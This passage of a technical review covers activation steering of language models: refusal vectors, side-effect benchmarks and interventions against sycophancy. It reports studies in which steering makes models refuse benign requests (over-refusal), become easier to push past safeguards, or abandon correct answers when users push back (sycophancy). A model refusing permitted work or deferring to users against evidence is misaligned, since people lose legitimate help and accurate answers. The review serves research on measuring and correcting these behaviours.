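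Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tests a non-linear alternative and reports that it works best where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface. A developer can use Braun's measures to tell when a vector is likely to be unreliable for a whole behavior, but not to identify which requests it will move the wrong way.

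### Turning up the strength

Joad and colleagues computed refusal vectors from 11 categories of prompt, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and some close to zero. They then tested every vector at several strengths on the same 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. The table shows results for five of the vectors on Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of benign prompts refused.

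| Source of the vector | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General unsafe requests | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Benign prompts that look harmful | 96 / 24 | 95 / 65 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 98 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

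These figures can be used to compare steering strengths with each other, but not with the unsteered model. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each kind, which is hard to reconcile with refusal rates of 95% and 25% at the weakest steering strength.

Refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts rise together, and the gap between them closes. This doesn't prove that the model became worse at telling the prompts apart, because a pure threshold shift also closes the gap once both rates approach 100%. Discriminability (d'), calculated from these rates, is more informative. It fell for all 11 vectors between strengths 10 and 30, by 0.2 to 1.2. With the vector from benign prompts that look harmful, the model refused 41 more benign prompts and one fewer harmful one. Some of the fall in d' could arise because the measure assumes bell curves of equal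 width, and the 11 results are not independent because they share the same prompts. Even so, steering probably did more than lower the threshold for refusing.

Weak steering can be more selective than strong steering. With the vector from general unsafe requests, raising the strength from 0 to 1 on Llama-3-8B increased refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 58%, but refusals of benign prompts only from 26% to 31%. At a strength of 2.5, the model refused 99% of harmful prompts and 100% of benign ones. A developer who tried only the highest strength would have missed the range where the vector was most useful.

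Strong steering also made the models' reasons for refusing depend less on the request. Joad and colleagues had another language model classify Gemma's refusals of 25 harmful prompts. Gemma said it was unable to comply in all 25 refusals when steered with the vector from requests that treat the model as a person, and it gave safety or ethical reasons in all 25 when steered with the vector from general unsafe requests. The effect was less uniform on Llama, where safety was the most common reason under the person-related vector but appeared in only 48% of cases.

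### Taking a direction out

Joad and colleagues also projected a direction computed from unsafe requests out of the activations at every layer. They tested Gemma on 47 prompts per category that it had previously refused. Gemma refused none of the requests for help with crimes or for hate speech, but it still refused 45% of the requests that treat the model as a person, so not every refusal depended on that one direction.

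Most people would want the opposite order. The unsteered model refused all of these prompts, so a single response to each can't show how it originally ranked them, but the ranking after steering makes little sense as a measure of seriousness. It is consistent with the algebra for a partly aligned direction, since removing r leaves the refusals that depend on something else.

The examples used to compute r also make a large difference. In a separate test on prompts from all 11 categories, projecting out a direction based on a single category removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while projecting out one based on a mixture of all the categories removed 81%.

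### Steering some cases more than others

Applying the same steering strength to every case can push nearly all of them to the ceiling, so a researcher might give each case its own strength. *Continuous Interpretive Steering* compared the two approaches on scalar implicature, the inference that someone who uses a weaker word means that a stronger one doesn't apply. "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" strongly suggests that not all do, but calling someone intelligent hardly suggests that they are not brilliant.

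The study sorted 121 pairs of words into five grades, from A (strongest inferences) to E (weakest). It computed one vector pointing from the literal reading to the implied one. Uniform steering applied this vector at the same strength to every pair, while graded steering applied it most strongly to grade A and most weakly to grade E. The score was the share of sentences whose steered activations were closer to those of the implied reading ("not all") than to those of the stronger statement ("all"). The table shows how much this share rose for two of the four models.

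| Model and method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, uniform | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA3, graded | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| OLMo, uniform | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, graded | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.005 |

In all four models, uniform steering raised the share more for grade E than for grade A, even though people draw the inference least readily for grade E. Only graded steering produced changes that followed the grades, but the experimenter had set its strengths by grade. The result shows that steering strength can control the size of the change, but not that the hierarchy came from the model.

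Spearman's rho between the scores before and after uniform steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. For graded steering it was between 0.27 and 0.39, which the study describes as preserving differences between items. Some of the original order did survive, but a rho in this range usually means that more than a third of pairs changed places. The near-zero figures for uniform steering may exaggerate how much it disrupted the order. The implied reading was rare before steering and almost universal afterwards, so many items must have been close to tied in one ranking or the other.

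In the simple case, uniform steering would produce a perfect correlation. That case doesn't apply here because the study compares each sentence with its own two readings, so each pair of words has its own w and responds to the shared vector at its own rate. The scores come from comparing activations, and the models' answers could be more or less orderly than those scores.

A developer could use graded steering to keep serious requests above mild ones, but would first need a reliable way to rank the requests. An ordering test would then mainly test that ranking.

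### When the effect follows the answer's letter

Many steering studies take their scores from multiple-choice questions because a model's probabilities for "A" and "B" are easy to read. Gao and colleagues tested whether a vector that seems to change a model's judgment actually changes its preference for a letter.

They used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behavior is taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They computed vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector from "taboo" to "expected" also pointed from A to C. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that had captured the judgment would shift answers toward whichever letter now meant "expected", while one that had captured the letter would still shift them toward C.

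The table gives changes in the log-odds of the target over the label or letter that the vector pointed away from. They are averages over four models and three such contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
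| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

With the original labels, steering multiplied the odds of the target answer by about 100, but most of this effect was a push towards a particular letter rather than a change in judgment. The shift towards the original letter stayed large in every reassignment, while the shift towards the intended label nearly vanished in one and reversed in two. Averaging the right-hand column over all six assignments cancels any constant push towards a particular letter and leaves a shift of 1.0, about a fifth of the shift measured with the original labels.

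The preference for the letter isn't universal. When Gao and colleagues also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen2.5-7B followed the label more than the letter, unlike the other three models. On Social Chemistry 101, where models rate actions as bad, OK or good, the results on average followed the label in all five reassignments. The researchers steered most of the models at earlier layers in those tests, which may partly explain the result. On NormBank, the vectors slightly favored the label at the middle layers and favored the letter only at later layers.

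Letter effects are a serious problem for a test of ordering. Suppose a vector adds 3 to the log-odds of C on every question. If C is always the cautious answer, all the case scores rise together, and the result looks like a threshold shift. If the tester shuffles the letters, which is normally good practice, the score rises on questions where C is the cautious answer and falls on questions where C is the incautious one, so the ordering appears scrambled. In both cases, the model's judgment of the situations may not have changed.

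Some of the wrong-way movement that Tan and colleagues found probably has this cause. In several of their sets, much of the variation in slopes depended on whether the target answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though they had balanced these when computing the vectors. A tester can reduce the problem by asking each question under every assignment of labels to letters and averaging the scores. Averaging the vectors from every assignment also helps. When Gao and colleagues did this with all six assignments, three of the four models followed the label more than the letter, and the fourth favored the letter only slightly.

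They also came close to measuring the ordering directly, using 1,532 pairs of situations that differed in a detail such as the person's role. The test checked whether the model gave the higher score to the situation with the more favorable label. With the original letters, steering reduced the share of correctly ordered pairs by only 1.5 percentage points more than random vectors did. But the gap between the two situations shrank by 0.7 to 1.7 log-odds units in three of the four models. This suggests that steering flattened the differences somewhat but caused little net reordering, although pairs that switched in opposite directions could have canceled out.

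A multiple-choice score can also predict poorly what a model writes. Gao and colleagues tested a published refusal vector for two Llama-2 models on both multiple-choice questions and written responses. On the multiple-choice questions, it raised the log-odds of the refusing answer by 2.8 for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. For the written responses, three language models rated how strongly each response refused, from 0 to 10, and the average rating changed by −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). Joad and colleagues, who computed their vectors from prompts without answer letters, did change how often models refused in writing. A developer who wants to know how steering affects refusals therefore has to score written responses, even though repeated sampling takes much more computation than reading the probability of a letter.

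## Side-effect tests for steering and what they leave out

A steering vector that changes how often a model refuses can also change how fluently it writes, how well it does arithmetic, and how readily it agrees with users. To find such side effects, researchers steer one behavior, give the steered and unsteered models the same tests of other behaviors, and compare the scores. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, an early critique, urged researchers to run these tests because steering often made models considerably worse at other tasks and many studies ignored or understated the damage. It recommended small versions of popular benchmarks and a check on perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well.

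Side-effect tests now cover dozens of behaviors, but they still mostly compare averages. They can therefore miss a change in how a model ranks cases within a behavior.

### Suppressing the wrong outputs

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

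For example, suppose a model completes sentences about a social group with a stereotype 50% of the time, with something that contradicts it 30% of the time, and with something irrelevant 20% of the time. Successful steering might change these shares to 40%, 40% and 20%. Steering that only suppresses irrelevant endings might change them to 50%, 40% and 10%. A score that counts endings contradicting the stereotype rises from 30% to 40% in both cases, but in the second the model produces stereotypes as often as before.

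The study's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning compresses a model's activations into fewer directions, so the vector for one behavior overlaps with the vectors for others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) similarly proposes that categories of behavior share parts of the model's internal representation, so steering one affects the rest.

Separating the kinds of output exposed this side effect but would not expose every change in the ordering. Even if the total share of stereotypes fell as intended, the model could have become more likely to stereotype one group.

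### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, or absence of side effects. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves behavior closely related to the target, so a model steered to answer more harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. Robustness specificity means the related behavior also persists when the kind of input changes, such as when a prompt is designed to get around refusals.

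The main case study tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, to reduce the risk that the vectors would make the models comply with everything. Four of the methods reliably increased the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the models answered, which rose from 68% to between 96% and 100% for Llama-3.2-3B. Steering mostly preserved fluency, general knowledge, mathematical ability and refusals of plainly worded harmful requests, although three of the methods lowered Llama-3.2-3B's safety score on those requests by 7 or 8 percentage points. However, steering consistently made the models more vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards.

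For each kind of specificity, Goyal and Daumé subtract the unsteered model's average from the steered model's rather than comparing individual requests. With the simplest method, a difference between average activations, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on look-alikes rose from 84% to 92%, but these averages don't show whether the steered model refused any requests that the unsteered model answered.

### Combining many averages

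Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models. They steered the models to be more harmful, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets covering seven aspects of safety. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

entanglement = √( (1/n) × sum of (y' − y)² ),

where y and y' are the model's scores on a dataset before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring the changes stops a gain on one dataset from canceling a loss on another. This matters because side effects can go in either direction. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right, and both shifts add to entanglement.

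The squaring doesn't help within a dataset, because each y is already an average, so opposite changes on individual prompts can still cancel.

Social behaviors (such as sycophancy) and moral and political judgments changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded vectors that disturbed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt meets a set condition, reversed much of the increase for harmfulness.

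Conditional steering could still be worse for the ordering. Two similar requests can fall on opposite sides of the condition, so that the vector is applied to only one of them. If the vector lowers refusal, a more serious request that triggers it could end up with a lower refusal probability than a milder one that narrowly fails to trigger it.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept in their responses. The full set contained 500 concepts. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the better of two prompting methods without also causing more side effects overall. The table gives some results for the smaller model on English prompts. A language model judged each quality on a scale from 0 to 2.

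| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR (learned vector, variable strength) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting, but its responses lost over four times as much relevance. The simplest vector did worse than prompting in all three columns. Steering still has the practical advantage that a developer can adjust its strength continuously.

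The overall side-effect score is the equally weighted mean of eleven rescaled changes in test scores. An improvement counts as a negative loss, so a gain on one test can offset damage on another, unlike in *SteeringSafety*. Yang and colleagues also report the tests separately and found that the steering methods ranked differently from test to test. However, those rankings compare only methods, and each test score is still an average over prompts and concepts.

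One of their other scores keeps some information about individual responses. It takes the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency for each response before averaging across responses, so a response that gets zero on any of the three gets zero overall. If half the responses expressed the concept in gibberish and the other half were fluent but didn't express it, separate averages for expression and fluency would both look moderate, while this score would be zero. However, it can't detect reordering because it doesn't compare each prompt's responses before and after steering.

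### Setting a limit on lost accuracy

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, asked how much a developer can change a behavior while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion weights towards and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction. For each combination, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behavior most without exceeding the limit on any of three benchmarks, and tested it on new questions. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy.

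| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

The three-point limit did not prevent losses on measures it didn't cover. At the steering strengths chosen to meet it, accuracy on a set of 64 mathematics questions fell by an average of 10 points, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%.

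Raj calculated the intervals from changes on individual questions, so a strict limit is somewhat sensitive to answers flipping between right and wrong. If steering flips equal numbers each way on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, accuracy stays the same, but about 60 flips in total would widen an ordinary 95% interval enough to exceed the one-point limit. Exceeding the three-point limit would take more than 500 flips.

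The behavior score is the probability the model gives to the answer that displays the behavior, averaged over all the questions. Raj therefore had the data for an ordering test, a case score for every question before and after steering, but used the pairs only to calculate confidence intervals. The study's rank correlation of 0.945 compares the sizes of 109 steering effects on two sets of questions and does not measure the order of the questions.

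Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep even less detail in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They pass or fail each steering method on control over the target behavior, preservation of general abilities, and robustness, using thresholds on summary scores at a single steering strength.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) is a closer precedent for comparing cases. It steered models away from these biases and separately measured the share of bias-induced errors that steering corrected (7% to 20%) and the share of correct answers it preserved (at least 90%). For a model with 70 correct answers and 30 bias-induced errors, steering at these rates would correct two to six errors and introduce up to seven new ones.

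### Forecasting side effects

A developer can't test every behavior after every change, so it would help to know in advance which ones steering is likely to affect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured how steering each of about 50 behaviors affected 67 behaviors. They used 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to borderline harmful requests, and generated 20 responses to each prompt across five steering strengths. A language model rated every response for every behavior on a scale from 1 to 4.

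Between 33% and 50% of behavior pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model, and the median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Many side effects were part of one broad shift toward either more elaborate or more terse responses.

A common shortcut for predicting side effects is to check whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. This similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In Raj's results, similarity also had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of steering one behavior on another.

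Ong and colleagues instead used text from the unsteered model to learn how a change at one layer affects a later layer. They then used a simple classifier for each behavior to predict whether the steered activations would show more or less of it. The method predicted the direction correctly for 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. The size of an effect depended mainly on which behavior was affected, because some behaviors change easily whatever a developer steers. The predictions can help a developer choose what to test first, but they can't replace the tests because about a quarter of them get the direction wrong.

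The forecasts also concern average effects. Ong and colleagues calculated how quickly each prompt's rating changed as steering got stronger, then averaged these slopes, so a rise on some prompts can cancel a fall on others. Even a nonzero average is less likely to pass the significance test when the slopes vary widely, and the study treats effects that fail the test as zero. The side effects most likely to change a rank order are therefore among the easiest to miss.

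### What an ordering test would add

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how badly models represented the views of 63 personas, each defined by characteristics such as nationality, age and sex, and then fine-tuned each model to do better on five of the worst-represented. Neither model showed a statistically significant average side effect across the other 58 personas. But the average hid a change in one model, Bielik, whose five worst-represented personas were all American before training and all elderly and Chinese afterwards.

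Some of this turnover was intended, since the training was supposed to move the original five off the bottom of the list. The new ranking also doesn't show whether the model got worse at representing elderly Chinese people or they merely took the places the Americans had left. A developer would need each persona's score before and after training to find out. But unlike the average, the ranking does identify a group to investigate.

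Much of the data needed to test steering already exists. Testers could calculate a rank correlation and a measure of spread for each behavior from Raj's answer probabilities, without any new model runs. They could do the same for side effects with the ratings Ong and colleagues collected, although with four responses per prompt at each strength, the results would be noisy. With 52 steered behaviors and 67 measured ones, there are 3,432 possible side effects, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 170 of them even if no ordering had changed. Testers would have to correct for this, as Ong and colleagues did for their averages.

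Preserving rank order matters more for some tests in these suites than for others. It matters for tests of caution and deference, because a model should be more cautious about a serious request than a mild one, and should give way less easily to a user who is dangerously wrong than to one who has made a trivial mistake. It matters less for general knowledge or arithmetic, where the hardest questions don't need to be the same before and after steering. For those tests, average accuracy and a count of newly wrong answers are more useful than a rank correlation.

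### Damage that leaves the ordering intact

An ordering test would also miss some serious failures that the existing suites catch. If steering lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question, the rank correlation and the spread stay the same, but the model's success rate on a question it used to get right 75% of the time falls to 52%, a drop that any ordinary accuracy test would detect.

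Broken text can be even more misleading. In Goyal and Daumé's study, one method that trains the vector directly on example responses raised the perplexity of Qwen-2.5-7B's responses from about 4 to 16 and cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 62% to 33%. Yet the model appeared to answer slightly more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its safety score on harmful requests rose from 88% to 93%. Both improvements could come partly from the damage, because a garbled response contains no refusal phrase and is unlikely to give usable instructions for causing harm. A tester who used refusal phrases to rank requests could therefore get a plausible ordering from a model that had become almost useless.

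Some responses can't be scored. When Raj tested written responses, steering sometimes made Llama 3.1 keep generating text until it reached the length limit, even after Raj raised the limit to 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded those prompts before judging the rest, and reported that they accounted for 12 of the 288 sets of responses. Anyone running an ordering test would have to report exclusions too, since otherwise the prompts where steering did the most damage would disappear from the ranking unnoticed.

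## Interventions that make a model less responsive to relevant details

Side-effect tests usually give a model the same prompts before and after steering, but they rarely check whether the model still changes its answer when a relevant detail in the prompt changes. For example, a user who asks how to get into a neighbor's shed without the key might add that the neighbor has lost the key and asked for help. That detail should make the model more willing to answer. If an intervention makes the model equally cautious with and without it, the model no longer distinguishes between two cases it used to treat differently.

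### Relevant details and irrelevant wording

A detail is relevant if it should change the answer, as the neighbor's request should. Adding "please" or reordering the options is irrelevant because the right answer stays the same.

A test that measures only one kind of sensitivity can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses the plain shed question 40% of the time, refuses it 10% of the time when the neighbor has asked for help, and refuses a blunter wording of the plain question 55% of the time. After an intervention, the rates are 40%, 38% and 42%. A test of rewordings would show a large improvement, because the effect of the wording fell from 15 percentage points to 2. But the effect of the neighbor's request also fell, from 30 points to 2.

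A tester can separate the effect of a detail from the effect of wording by varying the wording within each version of a case. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put every version of a moral dilemma to a model in three question formats, with the answers in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times. Averaging the 60 responses removes most of the effect of format and order, so the difference between two versions' averages mainly reflects the detail that changed.

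As with over-refusal, a study can show what a particular intervention did only by comparing the same model before and after it. A difference between two models isn't enough, and several prominent studies of lost sensitivity don't include a before-and-after comparison.

### Sycophancy as a response to evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views when it shouldn't. Developers often measure it by how many right answers a model abandons after a user disagrees. But a user's statement is also information, and sometimes the user is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy about facts is an excess of the useful tendency to revise an answer in light of new information in the conversation.

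Researchers tested two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. Models sometimes switched to the wrong answer when the user said "I believe the answer is" followed by that option. They switched much more often when the prompt attributed the same claim to a credible source such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. They also followed a source more often if the prompt said it had been right 90% of the time rather than 50% or 20%. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that switched usually chose the source's answer.

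The models therefore already rank claims by how reliable the source seems, although they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that it agrees mainly to please the user.

An ideal intervention would make models less likely to accept unsupported claims from users, and would not change how they respond to textbooks. Shapira and colleagues tested each model with and without system prompts that warned only about users. They also steered two open-weight models. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the added claim was correct. The interventions made models less likely to adopt claims from both users and reliable sources, and the two drops correlated at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight models.

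Those correlations show that a larger drop in one kind of adoption tends to come with a larger drop in the other, but not that the two drops are equally large. If the drop in adoption of reliable claims were always a fifth of the drop in adoption of users' claims, the correlation would be exactly 1, but the intervention would still be fairly selective.

A model can have a fairly low sycophancy rate and still hardly distinguish between users and reliable sources. Without any intervention, the frontier model Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, another frontier model, the rates were 78% and 98%. If following a reliable source counts as a hit and following a user counts as a false alarm, discriminability (d') is 0.19 for Opus 5 and 1.28 for Sonnet 5. "False alarm" is a loose label here, since half of the users' claims were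 correct.

This compares different models, so it doesn't show that training against sycophancy made Opus 5 less responsive. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is more confident in its first answer could be less likely to change it, no matter who makes the claim.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also made a direct before-and-after test by deleting a few weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely those responses would become if they set the weight to zero, using

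change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where the loss ℓ is higher when a response is less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. From the rest, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores to zero, about one in every ten million. None of the examples mentioned an outside source.

On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, Llama gave in 57.4% of the time before the deletion and 37.5% afterwards. Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. No score on a general ability test fell by more than four points, so the targeted deletion left the models' general abilities largely intact.

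The deletion did make the models less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of an answer in the direction the claim supported, before and after the deletion.

| Claim | Llama, from user | Llama, from reliable source | Qwen, from user | Qwen, from reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer to a model that was wrong | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
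| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a model that was right | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |

Before the deletion, reliable sources moved the models more than users did in all eight comparisons. The deletion narrowed that gap in seven comparisons and left it unchanged in the eighth, so the intervention caused flattening. For Qwen, the effects of reliable sources and users shrank by roughly similar proportions, and a reliable source still moved the model about one and a half times as much as a user did. For Llama, a user who gave the right answer moved the model slightly more than a reliable source did after the deletion.

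The sycophancy rate also doesn't show that the deletion weakened the effect of a reliable source's right answer on Llama by 53%, more than the 35% reduction in the effect of a user's wrong answer. Qwen did better, with reductions of 25% for the source's right answer and 42% for the user's wrong answer.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Sycophancy and following reliable sources therefore depend on many of the same weights, but not all of them, so a more selective intervention may be possible.

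### Why a low sycophancy rate can mean stubbornness

A model that never changes its answer has a sycophancy rate of zero but never corrects a mistake. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier remedies made models reject correct statements from users and defend their own wrong answers. They proposed training the reasoning that leads to an answer instead of only the answer.

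Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured caving and correction together. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, Lee told it that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether it was sure. The cave rate, k, is the share of right answers the model then abandons, and the correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers it repairs. If a share a of its first answers were right, then

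change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k.

Pushback therefore raises accuracy whenever a is below c / (c + k). A model with a fairly high cave rate can still become more accurate when challenged if it corrects enough of its mistakes.

Lee then steered Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers. The cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Suppose the model first gets 66 of 100 questions right, as it did in Lee's main test. Steering would reduce the number of right answers it abandons from about four to none, and the number of wrong answers it corrects from about five to one at most. Accuracy would hardly change, but a test that counted only abandoned right answers would show that sycophancy had disappeared.

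All three steering directions that Lee tried moved caving and correction along the same curve, much as changing a threshold moves hits and false alarms along an ROC curve. So the steering seems mostly to have raised the threshold for changing an answer at all.

Lee took those measurements without giving the model room to reason before its final answer, which makes a large difference. The next table shows the same unsteered model with two limits on the length of its reply to the challenge, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

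| Limit on reply | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

When the model can write more, its cave rate rises, which makes it look more sycophantic, but it also gets better at changing wrong answers rather than right ones. If changing a wrong answer counts as a hit and changing a right one as a false alarm, d' rises from 0.22 to 0.93. In a more extreme case, OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to respond immediately, so it would have scored perfectly on a sycophancy test. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

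These comparisons show how a test can mislead, but Lee steered Qwen3-4B only with immediate answers, so they don't show what an intervention does when the model can reason before answering. The damage to correction might be smaller with full replies.

One possible remedy is to steer only when the model's first answer is probably right. This would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which answers were right, but it raised accuracy by 0.4 points with the best available estimate.

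### Training a model to resist pressure and accept evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can make a model less likely to cave to users without making it less likely to correct its mistakes. In the paper, "unsupported yielding" means abandoning a right answer when a user merely suggests a wrong one. "Rational updating" means correcting a wrong answer after seeing a reference note with evidence for the right one.

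Before any intervention, four models with three to eight billion weights yielded on 17% to 74% of the questions they had answered correctly, averaged over four datasets. They updated on 54% to 64% of the questions they had answered incorrectly. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, the updating rates fell by 7 to 15 points. The evidence was identical, so part of that fall looks like sensitivity to irrelevant wording, although a reference note may deserve more trust than an opinion.

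Ma and colleagues then trained each model with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used one set of pairs to teach the model to keep right answers under pressure, another to teach it to accept evidence, and both sets in a joint version. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

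| Dataset | Yielding, pressure pairs only | Updating, pressure pairs only | Yielding, joint | Updating, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training on the pressure pairs alone made the model much more stubborn on EX-FEVER. Joint training prevented that and kept most of the reduction in yielding. Joint training failed on AQuA, where the model became more likely to yield than before.

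Across all four models, training on the pressure pairs reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The other four all involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more afterward. Ma and colleagues recorded a trade-off with updating in nine of the 12 combinations where yielding fell, but they counted small losses the same as large ones. For example, they counted Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA as a trade-off because updating fell by 1.2 points when the user presented the notes, although it rose by 5.0 points with reference notes.

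Of the 16 combinations in which yielding and updating did not improve together, seven remained after joint training. Its success with the other nine suggests that the training examples are part of the problem. If every example rewards a model for keeping its answer, a model that always keeps its answer will do perfectly in training.

Ma and colleagues argue that yielding and updating are hard to separate because they share parts of the model. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most strongly associated with yielding were also among the top 50 for updating. The directions for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, but this is weak evidence. Both directions come from comparing conversations that have a follow-up message with ones that don't, so both include the effect of receiving any follow-up message. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 in a related comparison but withdrew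 the result after shuffling the labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9.

Lee then used a better test, training a classifier to distinguish wrong answers that a model would correct from wrong answers it would keep, and checking whether the classifier could predict which right answers the model would abandon. Its predictions added information beyond the model's confidence when replies were short, but not when the model could reply in full. Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones may therefore depend on a shared tendency to switch answers, mainly when the model can't finish its reasoning.

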